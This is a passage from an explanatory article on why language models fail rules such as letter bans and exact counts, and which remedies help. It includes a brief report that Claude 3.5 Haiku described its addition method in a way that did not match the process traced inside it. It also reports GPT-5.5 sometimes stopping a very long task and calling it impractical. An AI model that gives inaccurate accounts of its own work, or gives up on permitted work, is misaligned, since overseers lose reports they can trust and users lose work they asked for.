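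Unlike in Vasileva's test, the per-rule rate didn't fall as rules were added. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that meeting several rules together is difficult, but that extra rules don't make each one harder. Their method of choosing tasks could have produced the same pattern, though, because they kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once. A task with a hard rule is less likely to be kept if it also has two other rules, so the three-rule tasks may contain easier rules or easier combinations.

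Xu and colleagues also found that every model passed more tasks than it would have if it failed each rule independently, by an average of 3 points with two rules and 6 points with three. They think this is because some tasks make all of their rules hard to follow. Of the tasks they analysed, 36% were failed by all 14 models and only 4% were passed by all of them.

Conversation length made no detectable difference. Models followed rules from the opening message as often as rules given just before the final reply, so compliance doesn't seem to drop within ten turns. Xu and colleagues cite another study in which accuracy fell over conversations of 50 turns.

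A second set of 1,471 tasks uses requirements such as keeping a persona, most of which a model has to grade. Models met 90.6% of these requirements, but there are nearly seven per task, so the best model met all of them in only 76.5% of tasks.

The hardest program-checked rule is the 26-sentence story from A to Z. Only the two Gemini models satisfied it, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 31 attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 of 31.

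This counts as one rule in the test, but it contains at least 26 separate requirements. If a model got each sentence right 92% of the time, it would complete the alphabet in about 11% of its stories, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 13%. At 80% per sentence, it would succeed about once in 330 tries. The number of rules in a prompt is therefore a poor measure of how hard the prompt is to follow.

### Hundreds of keywords

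Models did far better in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025), which asked 20 of them to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words, such as "customer" and "revenue". Each word counted as one instruction. When given all 500 words, the best model included 68% of them.

Reasoning models such as o3 stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of words and then became erratic. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o dropped quickly at first.

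Less than a year later, in May, Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, 2026). At 500 words, three of the original models scored within about 10 points of their published results. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list to as many as 10,000.

DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss required words at around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of them at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of them up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Above 5,000, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped and wrote that the report was impractical, while Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to use its whole output budget on reasoning and write little or nothing.

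These rates are per rule, and with this many rules even an excellent rate leaves almost no chance of a perfect answer. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words is missing about 50 of them. If failures are independent, a model has to include each word 99.98% of the time to include every word from a list of 500 in 90% of its reports.

Even so, the same model that includes thousands of required words fails more than half of Vasileva's seven-rule items. The kind of rule probably explains most of the difference. Once the model has written a required word such as "revenue", the word stays in the report, so the model can work through the list one word at a time. But an exact word count depends on every word in the text, and a change that satisfies one rule can break another. For example, adding a sentence to reach 50 words may spoil the acrostic.

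Arize suggests that its result makes long, detailed prompts practical, but acknowledges that the test checks only whether the output includes named items. The keyword scores are very weak evidence of how many rules a model will follow when a prompt mixes counts, order and banned letters.

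## What failures reveal about how models work

GPT-5.5 can include thousands of required words in one report, but it sometimes fails to avoid one banned letter in a short essay. Pass rates show this difference but don't explain it. Better clues come from where mistakes occur in an answer, which rule a model follows when two conflict, and measurements of its internal activity.

### Five possible explanations

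Suppose a model answers the running example with "protest", which contains a forbidden e. At least five accounts could explain mistakes like this, and they predict different patterns of error:

| Account | Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden letters | Tokens don't show their letters, and the model has learned some spellings badly | More mistakes on words with several tokens, and few on rules about whole words |
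| Likely text | Common words score so highly that the rule can't outweigh them | Mistakes lean towards common words, and rules that ordinary prose already meets rarely fail |
| Early commitment | The model chooses words before it can tell where they lead, and can't take them back | Rules about endings and totals fail most |
| Fading rule | The rule affects the model's choices less and less as the answer grows | Mistakes pile up late in the answer |
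| Unused information | The model's internal activity contains the right answer, but the output doesn't depend on it | Researchers can read the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For instance, GPT-4's cipher errors in McCoy and colleagues' tests fit a combination of the first two. The model may have produced likely text where its information about the letters was uncertain.

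Reasoning mode is a poor way to tell these explanations apart, because spelling out candidate answers in working text should help whether the failure comes from hidden letters, early commitment or unused information.

Tasks in which models read text give the hidden-letters account good support. In SyntaxBench, for example, accuracy falls on words with more tokens. Hou and colleagues found related mistakes on Gomoku boards drawn in characters, which involve no spelling. Tokenizers often merge several stones into one token, and this led DeepSeek-V3 to misread the board. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rows out one character at a time and did much better, although it once repeated itself for more than 12,000 tokens over a simple row.

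### Where the forbidden letter appears

When models fail to avoid a banned letter, they seem to fail early. Among 4,022 answers in Vasileva's data in which a model tried to avoid a letter and failed, 70.6% of the breaches fell in the first fifth of the answer. If the ban faded as the model wrote, the letter should turn up late. Vasileva concludes that models use the letter almost immediately or not at all, so their ability to avoid it doesn't wear out as they write.

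However, the figure covers only the first breach in each answer, and first breaches tend to come early even if the risk never changes. If each word of a 200-word answer has a 3% chance of containing the letter, the chance of at least one breach in the first 40 words is $1 - 0.97^{40}$, or 70%. Almost every such answer contains a breach somewhere, so about 70% of first breaches would fall in the first fifth, as Vasileva found. A 50-word answer would need a higher risk, roughly one word in nine, to give the same result.

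When the first breach comes early, the figure also leaves out the rest of the answer, so the letter could become more common towards the end without changing the figure.

Models that rarely slip offer a cleaner test, because their failed answers usually contain only one breach. With a constant risk, the median position of a single breach would be 0.5, where 0 is the start of the answer and 1 is the end. If the risk rose steadily from zero, the median would be about 0.71. These are some of the medians that Vasileva reports:

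| Model | Median position of first breach | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.01 | 566 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 0.01 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.13 | 511 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.20 | 427 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.23 | 144 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.38 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.44 | 34 |

The two GPT models had the fewest failed attempts in the table. Their medians are close to 0.5 and well below 0.71, which is modest evidence against the idea that a rule's effect fades as the text goes on. But the samples are small, and a ban's effect could still fade over several pages.

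DeepSeek's median of 0.01 is suspicious, because its replies without answer tags can include working text that starts by restating the rule and naming the forbidden letter. Vasileva filtered out many such cases, but only by searching for certain phrases near the start. DeepSeek and Kimi K2.6, which both often left out the tags, account for 960 of the 4,022 failures. A better measure would count every word that contains the forbidden letter and compare the rate in each fifth of the answer.

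Rules may also lose influence because they compete with each other, however long the answer is. Vasileva describes a 2026 study in which Fangrui Lv and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. They found that models spread their attention over all the subtasks in a prompt, including those that didn't matter at that moment. Steering attention towards the relevant subtasks raised performance by 6 to 10 percentage points without retraining. This competition could explain part of the decline on long lists of rules, but it doesn't explain failures on letter bans well, because compliance with those bans hardly fell when Vasileva added other rules.

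### When two rules cannot both be met

Vasileva's 444 impossible items show which rules models keep when they can't keep them all. In some items, two rules contradict each other directly. One bans the letter e and requires the word "telephone". The same rule of the pair tended to survive each time:

| Rule met more often | Pass rate in the conflict | Rule met less often | Pass rate in the conflict |
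|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | 73–100% | Avoid a letter they contain | 0–7% |
| Use no digits | 84–91% | Include whole numbers that add up to a given total | 0% |
| Alternate short and long sentences | 56% | Make sentences steadily longer or shorter | 7% |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 62% | Use no word twice | 2% |
| Put six animals in the right order | 33% | Avoid r, which is in all their names | 7% |

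The orderings in the first three rows held for all 15 models. The first ordering also held when Vasileva hid the conflict among two to six compatible rules. The last two rows are based on only three items each.

Vasileva summarises the results as three priorities: models put including something concrete ahead of avoiding something abstract, prohibitions ahead of requirements, and natural structure ahead of imposed structure. The first two conflict, since the required words took priority over a prohibition and the ban on digits took priority over a requirement. For the last two rows, Vasileva suggests something like a sunk cost, in which a model keeps the rule that took more planning.

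A simpler explanation fits every row. In each pair, the rule that survived is also the one that models meet more often when it is the only rule:

| Conflict | Surviving rule alone | Other rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| Required words against a letter ban | 98% | 47% |
| No digits against numbers with a given total | 99% | 49% |
| Alternating against steadily changing lengths | 87% | 52% |
| Linked sentences against no repeated words | 86% | 47% |
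| Ordered animals against a ban on r | 65% | 47% |

A model could produce these results by writing as it usually does, without detecting the conflict or choosing between the rules. It would then tend to follow the easier rule. Once it writes "telephone", for example, it has already broken the ban on e. Support for the sunk-cost idea would have to come from a test in which the harder rule of a pair takes more planning and the model still follows it.

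In the other 389 items, models faced a longer list of rules that couldn't all be satisfied at once. They again followed the easy rules more often. They avoided a forbidden word in 90–100% of cases and digits in 56–83%, but met an exact word count in only 2–7% and an exact character count in 0–7%.

These orderings fit the likely-text account well. Ordinary prose contains few digits and already mixes short and long sentences, so rules about digits and sentence length require little change. Including a required word takes at most one unusual choice, but a letter ban constrains every word choice.

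### Failing the same item again

Vasileva had three models answer each item five times. Almost all the drafts were different texts, but an item that failed once was far more likely to fail again than if each attempt had been independent. This suggests that the failures were not mostly bad luck in sampling.

Random sampling therefore isn't the main cause of the failures. But the result doesn't favour any one of the five accounts, because a word whose spelling the model has learned badly and a topic whose common words contain the forbidden letter will both cause trouble on every attempt.

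The failed drafts could also help explain why a model breaks the rule. If the same forbidden word keeps coming back, such as "cheese" in an essay about cheese, the most likely reason is that the word is so probable in that context. If the banned letter appears in a different word each time, the model probably has more general trouble applying the ban.

### How researchers look inside a model

A chat model represents each token as a long list of numbers called its hidden state, which starts out as the token's embedding. Each of the model's layers then updates the hidden state in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into scores for possible next tokens.

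Researchers use three main tools to study this process:

- **Probes.** A researcher collects hidden states for thousands of words and trains a small classifier to predict, for example, how many p's each word has. If the probe succeeds on words it hasn't seen, the hidden states contain information about the number of p's.
- **Layer-by-layer readout.** This applies the model's final step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. It shows which answer the model would favour at that point. Papers call it the logit lens.
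- **Activation patching.** The researcher runs two prompts, copies part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and sees whether the answer changes.

Probes and readouts only observe the model. Patching changes it, so it can test whether a piece of information affects the answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The researchers gave the model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they suppressed the internal activity that represented Texas and put in activity that represented California, the answer became "Sacramento". This swap showed that the answer depended on the representation of Texas, whereas finding that representation would have shown only that the model had linked Dallas to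 Texas.

### Right counts inside models that answer wrongly

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) applies all three tools to letter counting. It studies small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, before and after instruction training. A typical prompt is "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the model's most likely next token counts as its answer.

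The correct answers to the 10,000 questions were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%, and the models did little better. Before instruction training, the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Instruction training changed these patterns, but accuracy rose only to around 40%.

Yet probes could read the correct count from the hidden states. In Qwen2.5-3B, their accuracy depended on where they looked:

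| Position of the hidden state | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single token, for the letters in that token | Above 90% in the early layers |
| The last token of the word, for the whole word | Above 80% |
| The last token of the prompt, where the model answers | Below 80% |

The probes worked whether or not the model then answered correctly. Some of the information seems to be lost between the word and the end of the prompt, but apparently not enough to explain near-chance accuracy.

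Datta and colleagues then used the readout to find where the wrong answer took over. For about 100 questions that each model got wrong, they tracked the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. The gap widened most in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention added about 9 percentage points and its feed-forward block about 8, and the feed-forward block one layer earlier added another 4. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward block. They conclude that late layers suppress the correct count.

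For the patching, they paired prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is" and "The number of a's in apple is". They measured how strongly the model favoured the first prompt's answer by subtracting the average score of the two strongest wrong answers from the score of the right one. If that difference is $\Delta$, the effect of copying activity from the first run into the second is

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}{\Delta_{\text{first}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}$$

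If $\Delta$ is 2 in the first run, −1 in the second and 0.5 after patching, the copied activity restored half of the lost preference, a share of 50%. A negative share means that the copied activity made the correct answer less likely. One attention component in Qwen's final layer had a share of roughly −10% to −15%, which fits suppression. Small effects were scattered across many layers, and no single component carried the letter information to the answer.

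The case for unused information is good, but "suppression" may be the wrong word. Datta and colleagues looked only at wrong answers, which guaranteed a positive gap at the end. A readout from an early layer usually gives every answer a low probability, so the gap has to open somewhere later. The test also needs questions whose correct answer is 1. If Qwen's last layers push towards 1 on those as well, they are promoting a common answer in general, rather than specifically suppressing the correct one. The result would then also support the likely-text account.

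A probe could also do fairly well by estimating the length of the word, because long words tend to contain more of any given letter. Datta and colleagues tested the probes on unseen words, which rules out memorised answers but not reliance on word length. Comparing words of the same length would rule that out too.

The paper's data also support the hidden-letters account, since the models did worse on words with more tokens. Its explanation covers only small models that answer in one step. Even GPT-4 Turbo, which has no reasoning mode, was far better at the related task of counting all the letters in a common word.

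Hou and colleagues ran a similar analysis on Qwen2.5-7B after instruction training. Their probes read the hidden state of a string's last token and predicted how often each character occurred in the string. Scores were low at first, because the last token hadn't yet received information about the others, but rose sharply within two or three layers. To check that the probes were reading information in the hidden state, they also trained probes on shuffled labels, which scored much lower.

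The same model did very poorly at tasks that need this information. It spelled out 2% of texts as keystrokes and rebuilt none of them. The comparison isn't perfect, because those tasks also require long, exactly formatted answers.

Hou and colleagues' probe read character counts more easily from normal words than from words with typos, and least easily from random letters. They think this partly explains why models struggle with unusual text. But Larni and colleagues found that models usually handled random strings as well as English words, or better. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but how easily a probe can read the letters is evidently a poor guide to how well a model will use them. Hou and colleagues also note that their probe doesn't explain how models process characters.

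### Planning a rhyme

The early-commitment account seems to follow from the way a model writes, one token at a time. Anthropic's researchers expected this when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They guessed that it wrote each line with little forethought and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable substitute for parts of a language model, made up of 30 million units called features. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or rhyme. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

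They then changed those features to see whether the plan mattered:

1. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model towards "habit" and changed the words that came before it.
2. Adding a feature for "green" at the line break made the model likely to end the line with "green".
3. Making the same change at any other token had no effect on the last word.
4. Across 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

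So a model can choose a word in advance and write towards it. This rules out the strongest version of early commitment, in which a model never plans beyond the next token.

A bad early choice can shape everything a model writes after it. In one experiment, a model originally rhymed a first line ending in "light" with "night". When researchers made it plan to end the second line with "green" instead, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense and reaches the planned word but doesn't rhyme. This isn't a natural mistake, since the researchers chose the word.

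Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the tools missed some of the plans. They say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes.

Planning one rhyme is also much easier than planning a text without the letter e. A rhyme needs one suitable word at the end of a line, and the training text contains many poems that rhyme. A letter ban applies to every word, and the training text contains few examples because almost nobody writes that way.

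### Counting towards a line break

Old emails, court rulings and computer code often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict these breaks, a model has to track how many characters are in the current line, even though it reads tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

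The model does it roughly like this:

1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens on the current line.
2. It works out the maximum width from the earlier lines.
3. It compares the two to estimate how much room is left.
4. It compares that room with the length of the word it is about to write.
5. If the word doesn't fit, it starts a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses this internal count. In one text, the last line was 42 characters long. When they replaced the activity that represented 42 with the average activity for other lengths, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line. Removing the count made the model's predictions seriously worse only where the next token should have been a line break.

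This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because a probe can predict the count accurately and still give the wrong idea of how the model represents it. One linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). It modeled the count as a position along a straight line, although the counts actually lie on a twisting curve that takes up six dimensions.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small model as it learned the same task. Early in training, removing the part of its activity associated with the character count did not change its predictions. That part gained influence gradually, as the representation of the count formed. A researcher who finds such a structure therefore has to test whether the model depends on it.

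The line-break studies show that a model can do some counting even though tokens hide the individual letters. It can learn how long its tokens are and add up their lengths without writing out the steps. But the model had a huge number of wrapped lines to learn from, and it inferred the line width from the surrounding text, not from a stated rule.

The internal count is also imprecise. After the first layer, probes for the exact number had a typical error of about five characters. Later layers combine several estimates and are more accurate near the end of a line. An approximate count is often good enough for a line break, because a word usually fits or overruns by several characters, but not for a rule that requires exactly 300 characters. Such rules are among the hardest in Vasileva's test.

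### What a model's own explanation is worth

It would be much easier to ask a model how it counted. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, asking how it had added 36 and 59. Inside the model, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The answer was right, but the explanation didn't match the process they had traced. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, while its way of adding came separately, from training on the answers themselves.

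The example shows that a plausible explanation can be wrong, though one example doesn't prove that such explanations always are. A model's statement that it checked every word for the letter e is weak evidence that it did, so a tester should still run the checker.

Working text written before the answer is somewhat more useful because it can affect the answer. Suppose a model told to avoid the letter e spells out "protest" and then rejects the word. A tester can replace the e in the written spelling with another letter and let the model continue. If the model still rejects the word, the written spelling wasn't the reason.

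### Which account fits which kind of rule

No single account explains all the failures, and the evidence is much stronger for some kinds of rule than for others:

| Kind of rule or task | Best-supported account | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading characters packed into tokens | Hidden letters | Good: several tasks and models |
| Counting a letter in one step | Unused information and a pull towards likely answers, made worse by hidden letters | Good for small models, unknown for large ones |
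| Avoiding a letter throughout a text | Likely text | Moderate: outward evidence only |
| Hitting an exact length | Early commitment, combined with an imprecise internal count | Limited: the internal evidence comes from line breaks |
| Ending a line with a suitable word | Early commitment to a bad plan, when it fails | Limited: one model, and partly forced errors |
| Following many rules at once | Rules competing for attention | Limited: nobody has traced it for these rules |

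The idea that a rule's influence fades over the course of an answer has the least support of the explanations, at least for short texts. The studies of models' internals all used small or older models that answered without writing out their reasoning first, so a leading model in reasoning mode may fail for different reasons.

When a model breaks a letter ban, a tester can check whether it lacked information about a word's letters or favored likely text, without looking inside the model. The tester collects the forbidden words from failed answers and asks the model to spell each one in a new conversation, with reasoning mode off. If it misspells many of them, missing letter information probably caused the failures. If it spells them correctly, it had the information it needed, and the tester can check whether the words it used were more common than alternatives the ban allowed.

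## What makes compliance more reliable

A user can make a model follow a rule more reliably by letting it reason before it answers, or by checking the answer and asking again. A developer can also block rule-breaking tokens while the model writes, or train the model to comply. Each method works well for some kinds of rule and poorly for others.

### Reasoning mode

Reasoning mode lets a model check its candidate answers. In Tuck and Verma's Spelling Bee study, reasoning mode helped the Qwen3 models more with rejecting wrong words than with finding right ones.

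Other work suggests that reasoning can reduce compliance. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models on IFEval and a harder benchmark, ComplexBench, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. With the instruction, 13 of 14 models followed fewer IFEval rules, and Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. The models often focused on the content and neglected simple rules, or added a helpful explanation that broke one. Reasoning did help with some exact requirements, such as using the letter q six times.

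Some models lost very little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% normally and 90.2% both in its own reasoning mode and when prompted to reason step by step. The size of the loss may therefore depend more on the model than on the kind of reasoning.

Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide which prompts need reasoning. Using it recovered much of the compliance lost to reasoning, but 10 of the 13 models listed still scored lower on IFEval than when they were never asked to reason.

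*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) introduced MathIF, a set of 420 maths problems, each with one to three rules such as "no commas". Of the 23 open reasoning models tested, the best, Qwen3-14B, followed every rule on only 50.7% of the problems.

In the three models the researchers examined for this, compliance fell as the reasoning got longer. Harder problems could explain that, since they require more reasoning, so the researchers also lengthened a small model's reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its compliance fell steadily. They suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the rule and the answer.

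Results from repeating the rule at the end of the working text support this explanation, but the repetition also lowered maths accuracy. Qwen3-32B's all-rules pass rate rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its share of correct maths answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the per-rule pass rate barely changed, and correct answers fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

The MathIF and Spelling Bee results probably differ because the rules are the whole problem in Spelling Bee, while most of the reasoning in MathIF goes into the maths.

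The cleanest comparison comes from Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, who ran the same five Qwen3 models on IFEval with reasoning mode on and off. Four Hunyuan models, made by the Chinese company Tencent, served as a second test. The table shows how reasoning mode changed the pass rate, in percentage points:

| Kind of rule | Qwen3 | Hunyuan |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and overall structure, such as the number of words | +5.3 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
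| Exact form, such as no commas or all lower case | −8.5 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
| Other rules, such as forbidden words | +0.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

Senthil Kumar grouped the rules after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the Qwen3 column was bound to show a split. All four Hunyuan models, which are the real test of the grouping, showed the same pattern.

Part of the loss on exact form came from longer answers, which have more places for a stray comma. When paired answers were similar in length, the loss shrank to about two points.

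Reasoning mode had a small overall effect. Every Qwen3 model passed fewer items with it on, but the largest drop was only 3.5 points. The model with that drop passed about 45 items only with reasoning and about 64 only without it. By McNemar's test, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if reasoning made no difference. The Hunyuan models stayed level or improved.

None of these studies compares results with reasoning mode on and off for a leading model from 2026, so a tester who wants to know the mode's effect on such a model has to run both. It is also worth checking whether the model still reasons in its reply when the mode is off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) treats "produce no visible reasoning" as a rule that a model can break, and measures whether models still reason in the reply after a tester disables reasoning mode or asks for the answer alone.

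### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva tried three remedies for items with many rules, each on three models.

The first was to have the model write a plan before its answer, which made no difference. For eight rules, the formulas Vasileva fitted to the results give a per-rule pass rate of 63.9% with a plan and 64.0% without one. Two of the models, Claude 4.7 Opus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, tend to write a lot of working text anyway, so the instruction may have added little. A larger output budget helped DeepSeek more than planning did.

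The second was self-correction, in which the model received its own answer and had to check and revise it. The all-rules pass rate rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and didn't change for Claude. DeepSeek's gain may have little to do with the rules themselves, because a second pass also gives a model another chance to add missing answer tags.

The third was to generate five answers and count the item as passed if any of them met every rule. If a model has a chance $p$ of passing an item, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in $n$ attempts is

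$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $n = 5$, this is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, a gain of 47 points over a single attempt.

The real gains were much smaller, because a model that fails an item tends to fail it again. At best, five attempts added 22 to 24 points, whereas independent attempts would have added 51 to 54. If the model in the example above achieved two fifths of the predicted gain, its pass rate would rise from 20% to about 39%.

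Self-correction and retries allowed some models to handle one or two more rules before the rate at which they followed every rule fell below 50%. Five attempts cost about five times as much as one, and they are useful only if there is a way to identify the answer that passed.

### Checking with code

A program can do the picking. For a rule about letters, the simplest arrangement is a loop:

1. The model writes an answer.
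2. The checker tests it.
3. If it fails, the model receives a specific message, such as "'protest' contains an e", and tries again.
4. The loop stops when an answer passes or the attempts run out.

A specific message should work better than a blind retry because it identifies the mistake to avoid, so the model doesn't have to detect the e itself. But if the model fails because it can't find a word that fits, identifying the mistake may not help much.

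A model that can run code can write the checker itself. For the running example, it could search a word list with the single line of Python given earlier, without recalling any spellings. The model still has to write a good sentence about fish, but it can use code to check each draft for the letter e. It also has to decide to use the tool and translate the rule into code correctly.

Retries also magnify any fault in the checker. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers and the model can't solve a certain item. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts a bad answer within five attempts is $1 - 0.98^5$, or nearly 10%. The accepted answers therefore need a second check, either by another checker or by hand.

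### Blocking tokens

Constrained decoding prevents the violation while the model is writing. To ban the letter e, the software does this at every step:

1. It takes the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. It sets the probability of every token that contains an e to zero, including capital and accented forms.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. It draws the next token from those.

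Suppose the rule bans the letter e, the text so far is "A fish swims in a", and the model's options are "lake" (50%), "river" (30%), "pond" (15%) and "pool" (5%). The software removes "lake" and "river", which leaves "pond" at 75% and "pool" at 25%. No token with an e can enter the sentence, and the sentence still reads well.

The trouble starts when the model is partway through a word or phrase that needs the banned letter. Melcer and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability. If the software bans AA, the other three strings should become equally likely, but they don't:

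| String | Before the ban | Ideal result | With blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| AB | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| BA | 25% | 33% | 25% |
| BB | 25% | 33% | 25% |

The software allows an A at the start, but after that it allows only B. AB therefore gets all of AA's share, even if B is a terrible continuation. If the model gave B only a 0.01% chance after A, AB would still make up half of the output, instead of its ideal share of 0.01%.

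Blocking tokens that contain a banned letter can produce nonsense. When Mistral 7B had to write about the history of artificial intelligence without the letter a, it produced "investiging computionl modeles". The model had probably started "investigating" and "computational" before the software blocked the tokens needed to finish them.

One way to avoid the distortion is to let the model write freely, discard any text that breaks the rule, and start again. This is impractical for long texts. If each token has a 5% chance of breaking the rule, only about one 200-token text in 28,500 will follow it. A method called ASAp improves on this by ruling out each failed text before starting again, but it still finds the failures one at a time.

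Approximately Aligned Decoding, the method that Melcer and colleagues developed, also rules out the failed text, but it usually keeps most of what the model has written. It tends to back up to a recent point where the model had several plausible options. These are the results for the lipograms:

| Method | Quality (1 to 5) | Model steps per token of output |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.68 | 1 |
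| Blocked tokens | 3.56 | 1 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 321 |
| Approximately Aligned Decoding | 4.52 | 4.2 |

Every unrestricted answer contained the banned letter. ASAp scored badly because it often reached its limit of 2,000 steps with only a few words written. The new method came close to the quality of the unrestricted answers using about four times the computation, although one of its stories still included "lilac valms". Each method produced only 25 answers, and one person rated each, so the small difference between the ratings of 4.52 and 4.68 means little.

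A letter ban is the easiest kind of rule to enforce this way, because a word contains an e only if one of its tokens does. Other rules are harder to check one token at a time. Roush and colleagues point out that their filters treat each token as a whole word, so a filter that requires words of at least four letters would block "ing", even at the end of "swimming".

Rules about endings and totals can also leave a model with no valid way to continue. In the running example, a model that starts with "prob" has broken no rule yet, but no common seven-letter word that starts this way follows all the rules.

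*Self-Steering Language Models* (2025) describes a more flexible approach. One model, the planner, writes a program that controls how a second model, the follower, produces the answer. If the program fails, the planner receives the error and writes a new version, up to a set number of retries. In principle, such a program could count letters or backtrack when it reaches a dead end, which a fixed list of banned tokens can't do.

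Someone typing into a chat app can use only one of these methods, starting over. The others need access to the model's token probabilities, so they suit people who run open models and companies that run their own.

### Training with a checker as the reward

Training can make the model itself better at following rules, so that it needs no extra software when it answers. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded a small model, Tülu 3 8B, for answers that passed a checker, and the model improved on rule types it hadn't trained on.

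The score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of overall answer quality, fell by more than a third. Results on maths and general knowledge fell by only one or two points.

To reduce the damage, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that scored how well each answer responded to the request. An answer that passed the checker earned a bonus if this score was above a threshold and lost half a point if it wasn't:

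| Score (%) | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checker reward alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checker reward and quality score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

They describe the loss in rule-following as slight. That is fair for IFEval, but the gain on IFBench's unfamiliar rules shrank from 19 points to fewer than five. The training runs may also have differed in length or data, so the quality score may not explain the whole difference.

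Training with one kind of checker can affect other skills in ways that an average score doesn't show. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on either explicit rules or maths, then had them answer each test prompt 32 times.

Training on rules led the models to answer maths problems straight away instead of working through them, and they solved fewer competition problems even with many attempts. The largest changes were in the first token of the response. When Wei and colleagues changed only the opening, the chance of reaching a correct solution changed too, which suggests that the models still had much of the ability but started badly.

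Maths training raised Qwen3-8B's average score on IFEval, a test of rule-following, by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts it passed at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. After training, there were more prompts that the model always passed or always failed.

Training can raise a model's average score by making it more consistent on items it could already pass, which leaves less to gain from retries. A tester comparing a model before and after training should therefore report the share of items it passes at least once in several tries, as well as the average. Wei and colleagues ran each kind of training only once per model, so another run might give different numbers.

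### Whose score is it?

A test of a model with these remedies may measure the software around it instead of the model. If the software blocks every token that contains an e, a perfect score on "no e" is not evidence that the model can follow the rule, and only the quality of the text is worth measuring. If a checker picks the best of five answers, the result shows how often the model complies at least once in five tries, but it is an ordinary pass rate for the whole system.

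With reasoning mode or training, the model still produces the answer by itself, so the score can be credited to the model, but only in the mode and version that the tester ran. A model that writes a correct program to count letters has applied the rule usefully, but it hasn't shown that it knows how the words are spelled.

The right setup depends on the decision that the test has to inform:

| Question | Setup |
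|---|---|
| Can the model apply letter rules by itself? | Tools, retries and token blocking off; reasoning mode off in one run and on in another |
| What will users of an app get? | The app's normal settings and tools, with repeated runs |
| Can a company rely on its product to obey a rule? | The full system, with separate figures for broken rules, poor text, missing answers, time and cost |
| Did training teach a general skill? | The model before and after training, on unpublished rule types, with a separate test of quality |

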